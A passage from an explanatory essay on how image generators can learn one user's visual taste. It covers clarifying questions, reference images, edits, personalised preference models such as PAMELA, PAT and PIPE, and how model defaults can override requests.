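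The interview might help more with a new user who has rated ten pictures instead of 255, and help would be more useful there. Participants valued the interview and agreed strongly that it had given them a clearer understanding of their taste. That feeling is not good evidence that the descriptions were accurate, because in the poster experiment, writing down reasons led some people to choose posters they later liked less.

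### Treating every addition as a guess

*MAIA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used questions for the narrower purpose of helping people write a brief for a human artist. One participant wanted a laid-off truck driver to look like "a ghost in his own machine" but said nothing about the medium, size or colours. A language model can easily invent the missing details, and the client may not notice which ones it added.

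MAIA tracks eight parts of the brief, including lighting, composition and colour. It labels each one as not yet discussed, guessed by the AI, stated or confirmed by the client, or left to the artist. The AI may propose a gloomy blue palette for the truck driver, but it stays a guess until the client confirms it, and the final brief can't contain any guesses. A separate checking step looks for violations before each reply, and it sent work back in four of the fourteen sessions with surviving logs. The checker runs on the same language model as the rest of MAIA, so it may miss some of the same errors.

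Some of APE's users wanted to skip a question and couldn't. The label for things left to the artist solves this problem. If the owner doesn't care about the border but is forced to choose one, her choice becomes a requirement, and the system has to compromise on things she does care about to satisfy it.

Sixteen people wrote one brief with MAIA and another with an ordinary chat that used the same language model. They rated MAIA much higher for supporting their thinking (6.02 out of 7, compared with 4.33). Their ratings of how well the brief matched their vision did not reliably differ (5.44 and 5.06), nor did their sense of owning it. Three professional artists, who didn't know which system had produced which brief, saw larger improvements from MAIA in whether they could work from the brief without asking for more, but they compared briefs from only four clients. The researchers had also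 invented both commissions, so nobody was describing a picture they wanted for themselves.

### Do the questions lead the answer?

The main objection to asking questions is that a question can change what the person wants. Asking the owner which lighting she prefers suggests that lighting matters and that her answer should be one of the four on the screen. A language model also proposes features that have names, such as lighting, palette and style, so its questions may never touch on her wish for a poster that looks as if a friend made it. The written reasons in the poster experiment seem to have misled people in a similar way.

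One of APE's users began with a 21-word request for a large bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. Six drafts later, the prompt was 160 words long and included pastel murals, bright pop art and strips of light under the furniture. Wen and colleagues think the user was discovering what they liked, and another participant's comment supports this interpretation: "The question about lighting made me realize I cared about that." If they are right, this is the kind of learning Schön saw in his architecture student. But the record would look the same if the user had picked the least bad option each time, and nobody checked weeks later whether the user still liked the result.

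Systems that ask questions can let users correct them, but these safeguards may miss some errors. APE's users could choose "Other", but did so in only 31 of 676 answers, and 46 of the 64 users never did. Perhaps the options usually included what they wanted, though Wen and colleagues acknowledge that typing an answer may also have been too much trouble. The editable list got more use, accounting for 13 percent of all actions, so people did correct or add to what the system had recorded. They may still have let other errors pass, as people did in Grassi's experiments when they noticed a swapped photograph and said nothing. Users can also only use an editable list to correct things they can put into words.

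Picture answers avoid that limit, but the researchers disagree about them. Wang and colleagues kept MAIA to text because they feared that polished images would replace the client's half-formed idea. Some of their participants disliked this and asked to see pictures. APE's approach seems better suited to someone who can recognise a look but not describe it, while Wang and colleagues' fear is more plausible for someone who hasn't yet formed an idea. To help settle the disagreement, a study could give people the same questions with either words or pictures as answers and compare how varied their final images are.

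The objection is weak when someone has a definite requirement and just forgot to mention it. A person looking at a photograph of a red car won't say the car is blue because a question suggested blue. The objection is much stronger for the café owner, who is still working out what her poster should look like. Researchers could measure how much questions steer people like her by starting two groups from the same prompts, asking them about different features, and comparing the images they end up with.

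In the meantime, a system could limit the risk by letting the user answer "I don't mind" and leaving that feature open when she does. It could also ask only a few questions, about large decisions that are easy to name, and then go back to showing complete posters, because she can reject a complete poster for a reason that no question mentioned.

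## What can be learned from edits and reference examples?

The café owner may already own something that looks the way she wants her poster to look, such as an old print or a menu she kept from a holiday. She can show it to a system instead of describing it, or she can edit a draft herself. The system can learn more from either than from a click on one of four drafts, but it still has to infer what she meant.

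### One reference, three readings

Suppose she uploads a railway poster from the 1930s. It shows a mountain in flat shapes of cream and rust red, under a lot of empty sky, with a resort's name in wide letters along the bottom. She could hardly write a prompt specifying the exact red, the proportion of sky to mountain and the slightly blurred edges of the print. The picture contains all of these, along with much she may not care about.

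| What she may want from it | What the system should keep | A café poster that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The colours | Cream and rust red | A crowded drawing of her counter in those two colours |
| The layout | One large shape, empty space above, wide letters below | A huge blue coffee pot under a white sky |
| The mood | The feeling of a day off | A photograph of a window table in morning light |

All three posters follow the reference, yet they look nothing alike. A generator that copied everything would put a mountain in her window.

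A second reference can narrow this down. Suppose the three readings are equally likely until she uploads a piece of fabric in the same two colours. If the chance of such a match is 0.9 when she cares about the colours and 0.3 when she doesn't, the probability that she cares about the colours rises from one third to 0.6. The system could also make all three posters and ask her to pick one.

In *ToMigo*, Hegemann, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied what people mean by their references. They asked 100 people online to imagine commissioning a birthday invitation. Each person uploaded three pictures and explained how a designer should use them. The explanations ranged from a single word, such as "colors", to a paragraph. The researchers sorted what people wanted into ten types, including mood, art style, objects, composition, typography and texture.

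People also put their sets of pictures together differently. Some repeated what mattered, for example by including three pictures of balloons, while others added a picture for just one feature, such as a sample of lettering among photographs. Adding a word to a picture didn't always make its meaning clear, since "brightness" meant vivid colours to one person and light ones to another.

### From mood boards to learned styles

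Designers often collect references on a mood board, a collage of pictures, colours and materials that suggests a look without fixing a design. Image generators tend to treat a reference as something to match. In *IdeaBlocks*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) argue that this narrows the search too early when a goal is still forming. They watched seven people design mascots with image generators. When participants saw something they liked, they had to describe it in words, and rewording the prompt to change one feature often changed others.

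In their own system, the user picks a property such as image style, a direction such as watercolour, and a range that controls how far the results may stray. Twelve designers explored 2.13 times as many images with it as with a simpler tool, and the images were 12.5 percent more varied. Those figures don't measure whether the designers found what they wanted. Still, a range control would let the owner ask for something only loosely like the railway poster.

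Other methods teach the generator a look from several examples. In 2022, Rinon Gal and colleagues introduced textual inversion. A text-to-image model represents each word as a list of numbers. Textual inversion adds an invented word and adjusts only that word's numbers until prompts containing it produce pictures like the examples. The owner could then ask for a poster in the style of the new word without describing that style. Others train an adapter, a small add-on to the model. One of them, IP-Adapter, needs no new training for each reference. Wherever the model uses the prompt, IP-Adapter adds a parallel calculation based on the reference picture and sums the two results.

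A word learned this way can pick up anything the examples have in common. If all the owner's examples are railway posters, the word may produce trains as well as the rust red. A railway poster, a matchbox and a biscuit tin would be a better set, because they share little except the look.

Dislikes can help separate the look of an example from its other features. ViPer, a 2024 system by Salehi and colleagues, asked people to comment on a few pictures and used a language model to turn the comments into lists of liked and disliked features. This still requires people to put their preferences into words.

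*Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses one liked picture without comments. A language model that can read images extracts keywords for the picture's style, mood, theme and visual elements, and uses them to expand the prompt. The method also adds the keywords' numerical representation to the prompt's, after removing the part that overlaps with the prompt, so that the keywords change the look without displacing the request. In one example, the new picture copied both a black and grey colour scheme and some broken cars. The researchers present this as a success, but someone who liked only the colours would have to remove the cars.

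In *PrefGen*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learn a user's taste from several liked and disliked pictures. Some of their training pairs contrast a liked and a disliked picture made from the same prompt, so the difference is more likely to be in the look than in the subject. Most of their data came from about 50,000 simulated users, each with a written list of about fifty likes and dislikes, so all of these tastes could be put into words from the start. They also used choices by real people, but filtered out images that conflicted with widely shared preferences. That may have removed the unusual choices that a personal system can learn the most from.

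### A reading that the user can correct

With most of these methods, the owner can't see how the system has interpreted her reference until it makes the poster. ToMigo, by some of the researchers behind APE, shows her the interpretation first and lets her change it.

A language model lists the design choices it finds in each reference. It then merges these lists with the owner's written brief, looking for features that recur across the references or stand out in one of them. It must quote evidence for each choice it keeps. The result is a graph in which each node is a choice, such as "rust red" or "unhurried mood", and each link gives a reason, for example that the red supports the mood. The owner can rewrite a choice, delete it, or lock it so that later updates don't change it. The system can then make a new poster or alter the existing one to match the graph.

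ToMigo requires every reference to contribute at least one feature, on the assumption that the user had a reason for providing it. Even a picture added as an afterthought will therefore affect the poster.

In the first of two user studies, 120 people described design ideas with a short brief and four to six references. They also listed the features they most wanted, which ToMigo was not given. Across 280 ideas, they rated ToMigo's list of choices 4.22 out of 5 on average for matching their vision. Designs made from the graph scored 3.98, statistically equivalent to the 4.02 for designs made without it. The graph therefore didn't improve the first draft, even though ToMigo had interpreted people's wishes well.

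The list's high score is less impressive because people's briefs already included 49 percent of the wanted features and implied another 35 percent. The remaining 16 percent contradicted the brief, were unrelated to it or were only weakly implied. Hegemann and colleagues take these as a sign that intentions develop during design. But participants listed all the wanted features before seeing any generated design, so they may have forgotten to mention some in the brief or relied on the references to show them.

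In the second study, 31 people brought their own ideas and references and worked for up to fifteen minutes with either ToMigo or an ordinary chat that could make images. ToMigo was rated higher for helping people work out how to generate the best design (3.88 vs. 3.07). The two systems' ratings did not differ significantly for helping people give instructions or develop their intentions.

The interviews were more favourable. One participant found it easier to edit choices that ToMigo had already written than to fill in "empty boxes", and said the word "composition" alone would not have made them think of something like a layered composition. Two others found the number of choices overwhelming. The list could give the café owner words they lack, but like APE's questions, it may leave out qualities that have no name. ToMigo partly makes up for this by also giving the image generator the original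 references for a new design.

### Learning from what people change

An edit can show which part of a draft someone disliked and what they wanted there instead. Much of the research is about writing, where anyone can change a draft by typing.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a writing assistant called CIPHER, which works as follows:

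1. The assistant writes a draft and the user edits it.
2. If the user has changed more than a little, a language model compares the versions and writes a description of a preference that would explain the changes.
3. The assistant stores this description with a record of the document it came from.
4. For the next document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt.

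The third step matters because the same person may want bullet points in their notes and a chatty tone in emails to friends. When the researchers had the assistant learn a single preference for all kinds of documents, its summaries needed more editing than when it learned nothing.

CIPHER reduced editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails. However, the user in these tests was GPT-4, which followed written preferences such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". Three people who later edited some of the summaries also followed preferences that the researchers gave them. Words were therefore enough to specify the goal, as in APE's tests on IDEA-Bench.

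In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tried simpler versions of the method with simulated and real users, who adapted summaries for audiences such as children or busy managers. With simulated users, a single edited example was enough to improve the next summary. With thirty real users, giving the model their earlier edits as examples produced no significant improvement. Keeping a running list of inferred preferences seemed to help, but only eight people used that version, and all of them appeared to have mostly cut sentences. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method had provided any benefit.

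In one note, the model wrote that "the user shortened the summary significantly" but didn't record how long the result was, and later summaries didn't get shorter. The simulated users were much more thorough than people. Their revised summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 88 for people's. The evidence is limited because the researchers excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, some for rushing and others for leaving the first summary unchanged.

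People probably cut sentences because cutting is easy. Similarly, the café owner will delete a cup or retype a heading long before she redraws the lettering, so her edits may reflect what is easy to do in the tool more than what bothers her most.

### Corrections, and text that people leave alone

Many edits have nothing to do with style. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 medical visits. They estimate that more than 45 percent of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that wasn't in the input. A model that learns to imitate such edits may start inventing test results.

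To avoid this, they split each revision into the smallest changes that each had a single purpose, then discarded those that the input didn't support or that reflected one clinician's personal preferences. In tests with simulated edits, training on all the changes made the model add more unsupported content, while training on the filtered ones kept much of the improvement without adding more. A system learning one café owner's style should also ignore her corrections to the opening hours, but it should keep the changes that reflect her personal preferences, since those are what it needs to learn. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a simple filter for emails, in which a language model first checks whether an edit concerns format or style and learns nothing from the edit if it doesn't.

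What people leave unchanged is even harder to interpret. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people write personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. They wrote some alone and edited AI drafts for the others. Their edits moved the drafts towards their own style, with small changes such as "cozy" to "comfortable". But on an automatic measure of style, the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote alone. The writers still felt that both kinds of text represented them equally well.

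They may not have noticed what remained of the AI's style, or may not have cared. The measure may also have picked up features that don't matter to them, and it compared texts written for different tasks. In any case, a system that takes the finished text as a sample of someone's style will partly learn from its own writing. Few people may edit enough to prevent this. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers were told to edit an AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and their edits were much rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected.

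### Imitating a writer from samples

Text that someone wrote before seeing any AI draft avoids this problem. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes PROSE, a successor to CIPHER that infers preferences from a user's writing samples instead of their edits. The preferences in its test set also have names, such as "formal tone" and "alliterations".

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested whether models could copy a style without any description of it. They gave six models five samples by the same author and a summary of another text by that author, and asked for a new version in the author's style. The 400 authors wrote news, emails, forum posts or blogs. One of the tests was a program that judged whether the same person had written the imitation and the original. These are the shares of imitations by Gemini-2.0-Flash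 that passed:

| Type of writing | With five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 97.4% | 93.9% |
| Emails | 96.4% | 86.0% |
| Forum posts | 65.9% | 53.3% |
| Blogs | 21.3% | 10.4% |

We can learn little about imitation from the news result, because nearly all the articles passed even when the model had never seen the author's writing. Journalists write in similar ways, and the program may also have recognised their topics. The samples doubled the pass rate for blogs, where personal style varies more, but most imitations still failed. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

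Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that such samples vary less in style, which makes it harder to separate the author's habits from the effects of the topic. The biscuit tin and the matchbox would help the café owner for the same reason. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

Musicians also work from references. Amuse, a 2025 songwriting tool by Kim, Lee and Donahue, lets users draw inspiration from several media. Someone who offers a favourite recording might want its tempo, its instruments or the closeness of the singer's voice, so the recording would be ambiguous in the same way as the railway poster.

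### Rejections, edits and references compared

A rejection usually reveals the least. If only one poster in a thousand would satisfy the owner, she will reject almost any draft, so a rejection provides only about 0.001 bits of information. It is more informative if the system can also rule out similar posters, but it is unclear which similarities matter.

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of feedback from 21 professional designers on AI-made web pages: choosing the better of two pages, writing comments, marking problem areas with short notes, and editing the page directly. A language model revised the pages according to the comments and marks. Six researchers then judged pairs of pages without knowing which one the designers' feedback favoured.

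The researchers agreed with the designers on 76.1 percent of pairs from direct edits, 63.6 percent from marked areas, 57.3 percent from comments and 49.2 percent from choices, the last being about chance. The comparison favours edits, because a page that a professional has just repaired should be better than the original, whereas the choices were between two drafts that had both passed a quality filter. Each edit took nearly three and a half minutes, while designers made almost five choices a minute. When the researchers trained models on each kind of feedback, marked areas gave the best results overall.

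The study was about general quality, not one person's goal, but marking an area should still suit the café owner well because she can circle the lettering and write "not this" without knowing what is wrong with it.

| What she does | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a draft | Something is wrong with it | She may like most of it, or just want to see more |
| Edits a draft | Which part is wrong and what she would prefer | She may be correcting a fact, or changing only what is easy to change |
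| Gives a reference | A look unlike any draft so far | She may want only one feature of it, or have found nothing closer |
| Accepts a draft | It is good enough for now | She may be tired of looking |

Gröner and Chiou faced the last problem in their own data, where participants might have left a summary unchanged because it was good or because they had made little effort. The owner's system could look at the edits and drafts that came before she accepted. If her edits were getting smaller and the drafts were getting closer to her references, she is probably satisfied. If she was making large changes and suddenly stopped, the system should save the poster and show it to her again the next day before treating her acceptance as evidence of what she wanted.

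## How well can a model predict one person's taste?

A system should be able to learn something about the café owner's taste from a year of her choices, edits and accepted posters, and could then produce a better first draft of her next poster. Models that use a person's past judgments usually predict new ones better than models that treat everyone alike, but for new users the advantage can be as small as two more correct predictions in a hundred. Even perfect predictions of what she likes would not show what she wants this particular poster to look like.

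### How much taste do people share?

The more people agree about which pictures they like, the less personal data a model needs. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, found that agreement depends on the kind of picture. They correlated each person's ratings of images of faces, landscapes, buildings and artworks with the average of everyone else's. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement with the rest, and 0 would mean no relation. Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, give the average correlations as 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, 0.38 to 0.40 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks.

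Any two people agree less than this, because averaging a crowd's ratings cancels out individual quirks. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) puts agreement in the same study at 66 percent for faces, 29 percent for landscapes, 12 percent for architecture and 8 percent for art. The pattern was the same when people showed their preferences by tapping keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018). Vessel suggests that judgments of faces and landscapes matter more in daily life, so people come to value the same features in them. A café poster is an artefact, so agreement about it is probably closer to the figure for art.

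Low agreement could also mean that people answer carelessly. To separate carelessness from real differences in taste, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. A painting that most people rate highly reflects shared taste, while a rating that is higher than other people's both times reflects private taste. Changes between the two sessions are mostly noise. Among the women who rated by their own taste, private taste accounted for about 75 percent of the lasting differences for paintings and 40 percent for faces, so a personal model has a good deal to learn.

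The percentages depend on the pictures, however. If the pictures are all about equally good, people have little to agree on, and taste looks more private. Drafts from a good image generator are often this close in quality.

Professional designers disagree too, though there is no direct measure of how much their tastes differ. The ten designers in Zhu and colleagues' study agreed only modestly about posters and logos, but they judged the work against a brief and may have read the brief differently. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues' study of web pages compared designers with researchers. To find out how much of the disagreement lasts, designers would have to judge the same work twice, as Leder's participants did.

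Models can predict some of what people like from the picture alone. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* found that models predicting moment-to-moment beauty from a film's visual features also worked for other viewers, though less well for the artistic film *Loving Vincent* than for the nature film *Home*. Other preferences depend more on the viewer's life. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Vessel describes making AI "paintings" from photographs that matched people's own memories and identities. People rated the images made for them higher than those made for someone else. If the café owner loves railway posters because her grandfather drove trains, a model that uses only colours and shapes may wrongly predict that she will love other rust-red images.

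### Placing a new person among known ones

In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) present PAMELA, a dataset of about 70,000 ratings of generated images from some 200 people. They made 5,077 images with the generators Flux 2 and Nano Banana. About 2,000 were in artistic styles, and the rest looked like photographs of subjects such as buildings, food and products. Fifteen people rated each image by moving a slider between "bad" and "excellent" according to how beautiful they found it and how much they liked it.

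The researchers then trained a model, also called PAMELA, to predict these ratings from the picture, its prompt, a description of its content and style, and details about the rater such as age and gender. The model also has an embedding, or list of numbers, for each person in the training data. Training adjusts these numbers to help predict that person's ratings.

A new person has no such list, so PAMELA borrows one:

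1. The new person rates 15 pictures.
2. An image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and PAMELA averages these lists, giving more weight to pictures the person rated highly.
3. PAMELA compares the result with the same kind of average for each known person and finds the five closest.
4. It blends the embeddings of those five people, with the closest counting most, and uses the blend to predict the new person's ratings.

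Maerten and colleagues tested how well PAMELA could predict, for 27 new people, which of two pictures each person had rated higher. PAMELA was right 66.3 percent of the time, compared with 64.3 percent for HPSv3, a reward model that gives a picture the same score for every viewer. Guessing would give 50 percent, so most of PAMELA's improvement over guessing did not depend on knowing who the person was.

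The two-point advantage may be overstated. When new people rated only five pictures, the best setting reached 64.1 percent, slightly below HPSv3. Accuracy was also lower with 20 or 25 pictures than with 15, at about 65 percent, although more information ought to help. The researchers report results for these settings on the same test ratings as the main result, so the higher accuracy with 15 pictures may be partly luck. The averaging step could be part of the problem, because a picture with a low rating still pulls the average towards itself, only less strongly. The average therefore partly reflects which pictures the person happened to see.

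Removing the embeddings improved PAMELA's predictions for new people, whose embeddings were based on the tastes of five people who seemed similar. Maerten and colleagues suspect that the model relied more on demographic details without them. The embeddings did help for people in the training data, who had rated 365 pictures on average.

### When personal data helps more

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, found a larger benefit with a simpler model of the person. Their system, PAT, scores every picture on 50 visual dimensions, which they condensed from 512 labels for things like art style, palette and mood. Each person has a weight for each dimension, and the predicted liking for a picture is

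r = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ₅₀s₅₀,

where s is the picture's score on a dimension and λ is the person's weight for it. PAT finds the weights by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the person's past choices. It starts from weights that suit people in general and moves away from them only as far as the choices justify, so three odd clicks don't produce an odd profile.

The test used 631 people from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of choices between generated images. For each person, PAT learned from some of their choices and predicted 50 others.

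| Model | People tested | Correct without the personal part | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAMELA, on its own images (HPSv3 as the comparison) | New | 64.3% | 66.3% |
| PAMELA, average over three datasets | New | 71.9% | 70.6% |
| PAMELA, average over three datasets | In the training data | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| PAT | In the training data | 69.5% | 77.1% |

Most PAT users had supplied more than 60 choices to learn from, but that can't be the whole explanation, because even those with 11 to 20 choices gained at least 5.5 points. Pick-a-Pic may also make the task easier. Its users wrote their own prompts and often compared several pictures for the same prompt in a row. Bai and colleagues held back individual pairs for the test, so PAT may have learned from one choice and been tested on the next for the same prompt. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning what a person wanted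 from that prompt rather than their broader taste.

Pairs on which people disagree are a harder test, because a model can't do well on them just by predicting the popular choice. On such pairs, PAMELA was right 61.4 percent of the time for people in its training data and 55.2 percent for new people. Popularity may still explain part of this accuracy, since a model can beat 50 percent by predicting the majority choice wherever the split is uneven.

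Many of the other errors involve pairs of pictures that a person liked almost equally. When Maerten and colleagues excluded pairs with similar ratings, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80 percent. HPSv3 improved almost as much, so PAMELA's lead grew only slightly. People's own inconsistency also limits how accurate any such model can be.

### Pictures made for one viewer

A small gain in prediction might still add up when a system searches through many drafts. Maerten and colleagues tested this with 18 prompts and six people from the training data. For each person, a language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, an image generator drew them, and PAMELA scored the images. The prompt that scored best was the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds. They repeated the test with HPSv3 and Q-Align, which give an image the same score for every viewer.

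Participants then chose one picture from each pair they were shown, without knowing how either had been made. The researchers used 7,650 comparisons to score each method on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. The last column shows how often, based on these scores, each kind of picture should be chosen over the original.

| Picture | Score | Expected wins against the original |
|---|---|---|
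| Optimised for the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| Optimised for someone else | 1038 | 53% |
| Original, not optimised | 1016 | 50% |
| Optimised with HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Optimised with Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

The viewer's own version should beat a version made for someone else about 54 percent of the time, which is a real but faint sign of personal taste. Nearly half of the improvement over the original came from optimising for any person, not specifically for the viewer. These six people had already given the system far more than 15 ratings, so a new user should expect less.

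HPSv3 was almost as good as PAMELA at judging existing pictures, but searching for pictures that it scored highly made the pictures less appealing. Maerten and colleagues found that it pushed them towards an oversaturated, generic look. A search can exploit a scorer's mistakes, so accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to how useful a scorer will be for making new ones.

### A person as a mixture of types

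*PIPE: Personalized Image-generation via Preference Encoding* (Ryu, Hsu and colleagues) describes a person as a mixture of base user types. Each type has its own way of scoring pictures, and the person's score is a weighted sum of the types' scores. PIPE estimates the weights from the person's choices between pairs of pictures, then passes them to the image generator through an IP-Adapter, a kind of add-on that can also supply a reference picture.

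Suppose there are three types, nostalgic, minimalist and playful, and the owner's weights for them are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A worn poster scores 3, 0 and 1 on the three types, so its weighted score for her is 2.1. A plain poster scores 0, 3 and 0, which comes to 0.3. With a difference of 1.8, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that she will choose the worn poster 86 percent of the time. The system only has to learn a few weights, so it needs fewer of her choices than it would to learn her taste from scratch.

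But if every type gives two posters the same score, every mixture of types does too. The system therefore can't learn from any number of clicks that the owner wants a poster to look as if a friend made it, if that quality doesn't affect any type's scores. If weights can't be negative, a mixture also can't reverse a preference that all the types share. For example, if every type scores even lettering above wobbly lettering, the system will predict that the owner prefers even lettering. A negative weight could fix this, but it would also reverse that type's other preferences.

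Her weights also stay the same from job to job. If she likes hand-drawn letters on posters but not on menus, the mixture can reflect this only if one of its types already includes that difference. Such differences are common enough to matter. Chamberlain describes a study in which how much people liked symmetry in one kind of image didn't predict how much they liked it in another.

Adding types or dimensions helps only up to a point. PAT's accuracy rose from 75.3 to 77.1 percent when Bai and colleagues increased its dimensions from 20 to 50, and then stayed level up to 100. The remaining errors may be noise, but all 100 dimensions came from the same 512 labels, so they couldn't represent anything those labels left out.

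In *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025) make the stronger assumption that people fall into groups whose members mostly make the same choices. Someone who shares one group's taste in colour and another's in lettering fits neither group, but a mixture can at least place her between them.

PIPE's pictures won 66.2 percent of comparisons against SDXL, a standard image generator, and 63.2 percent against PPD, an earlier personalised method that Dang, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025). We can learn little from a win rate without knowing who or what judged the pictures, since a picture can score well on a formula fitted to someone's clicks and still not please that person.

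In Bai and colleagues' test of PAT's pictures, GPT-5.5 inferred each user's taste from ten of their recorded choices, then judged the pictures. It preferred PAT's picture to the ordinary one 63.0 percent of the time. General quality scores showed no such advantage, so PAT was probably matching something particular to each profile. In *Premier*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also represent new users as combinations of known ones, but their judges were human experts who had seen six pictures from the user's history. Neither group asked the users themselves to judge. A language model or an expert can see the pattern in someone's history but may miss the reason for it, such as a grandfather who drove trains.

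### Weighing a model's internal numbers

Predicting one person's taste doesn't strictly require types or labels. A vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, turns each picture into thousands of numbers as it computes an answer. In *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) took these numbers from a middle layer and learned a separate set of weights for each person, so that the weighted sum came close to that person's ratings. They didn't change the model itself.

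The researchers sampled 200 people who had rated photographs and 200 who had rated artworks. For each person, they fitted the weights to 10 or 100 rated images and tested those weights on 50 more. With 100 images, this method predicted ratings much better than showing the model examples in a prompt or retraining it to state a score in words. The model evidently contained information relevant to a person's taste that it didn't use in its written answers.

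Ryu and Yanaka also avoided a common way of exaggerating success by checking how well the predictions ordered each person's own ratings. Some people rate everything generously and others harshly, so a model can appear to predict their tastes when it has only learned how high each person tends to score. These habits don't affect the order of one person's ratings.

The internal numbers reflect some visual qualities better than others. On a separate set of photographs, weighted sums of these numbers correlated at about 0.7 with ratings of how vivid the colours were, but at only about 0.3 with ratings for the rule of thirds, a convention about where to place the subject. A model may therefore learn the café owner's taste in colour sooner than her taste in layout.

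### Learning from people who do not exist

Few people have rated enough pictures to train a large model, so researchers often simulate users. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) created 80,000 simulated users in *PreferThinker*. They asked 100 people which visual elements mattered most to them and kept the five most popular: art style, colour, detail, medium and saturation. Each simulated user got random likes and dislikes from a list of 288 words covering these elements. An image generator then used ordinary prompts with these words added to make pictures that the user would "like" or "dislike". PreferThinker learned to infer a user's profile from such pictures and to score new pictures against it.

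A model can do well on this test by recovering the words that went into the prompts, but the café owner's choices don't come from a list of words. Simulated users also don't get tired, change their minds or like a picture for the memories it brings back. Their likes are random, so they lack the patterns in real tastes. Someone who loves faded railway posters probably has views on lettering that go with them, and a model trained on random combinations won't learn that connection.

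The invented data can still teach a model to recognise styles and compare pictures carefully. But PASTA needed human sessions as well as simulated ones, and Gröner and Chiou's writing assistant showed no clear benefit for real users. In *PIPBench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected data from both real and simulated users and found important limitations in existing methods. With both kinds of data, researchers can train a model on simulated users and test directly how much of its accuracy it keeps with real people.

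### Liking a poster and wanting it

The owner likes plain design. When she wants a garish poster for a children's breakfast, she may still find a plain one more beautiful and be happy to hang it at home, but it wouldn't suit the breakfast.

People can set their own taste aside when asked. Leder and colleagues told half of their participants to ignore what they liked and rate the pictures as others in general would. This hardly changed which faces were rated highest, and the two groups' average ratings of faces correlated at 0.98. For abstract paintings, the correlation was only 0.64. The owner faces a similar task when she picks a poster for her customers, and a record of what she likes will help least with the kinds of pictures on which tastes differ.

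Optimising for taste can also override what someone has plainly asked for. One prompt in the PAMELA study was for a picture of giant mossy rocks floating in clouds, inspired by surrealist art. PAMELA steered it towards a realistic photograph. Maerten and colleagues present this as evidence that people prefer realism, which may be true of their raters, but the prompt was for a surrealist picture. Another prompt described plants against raw concrete walls. The language model that rewrote it had instructions to keep the original content, but it added a mystical forest in two separate runs for one user and a city street in two runs for another.

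A system with fixed weights can go wrong even if it obeys the prompt. Suppose the owner usually likes empty space and muted colours, but asks for a garish poster. If the system considers only garish posters but still applies her usual weights, it will rank the least garish one first.

Her taste is more useful as a first guess that other evidence can overturn. Suppose her choices over the past year suggest a 90 percent chance that she wants a plain poster and a 10 percent chance that she wants a garish one. She then types "loud and silly, for children". If she would write that 60 percent of the time when she wanted a garish poster, but only 2 percent of the time when she wanted a plain one, the chance that she wants a garish one rises to 77 percent. A system that only looks for the highest taste score doesn't make this calculation.

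People may mostly want things they like, and the children's breakfast may be a rare exception. To check, researchers could have people rate how much they like various posters, ask them to pick posters for several jobs, and count how often the ratings predict the picks. Meanwhile, a system could include a poster that her taste profile ranks near the bottom in the first set it shows her. If she picks it, the system should give the profile much less weight for the rest of that job.

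## Do models replace the user's goal with their own defaults?

The model added the steaming cup to the café owner's first draft by default, because her request for something "warm and inviting" left almost everything open. Defaults harm her if they override what she did ask for, if they make every draft alike, or if she settles for them or comes to like them. Researchers have directly measured how image generators override requests. There is plenty of evidence that models' output is narrow, though how narrow is disputed. Researchers know much less about whether the drafts change what people want.

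### Training towards average appeal

A generator tuned with an ordinary reward model learns to make what most people like. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested what happens when a user asks for something most people would call ugly. They focused on qualities that artists use deliberately, such as blur, clashing colours, gloomy lighting and negative emotions.

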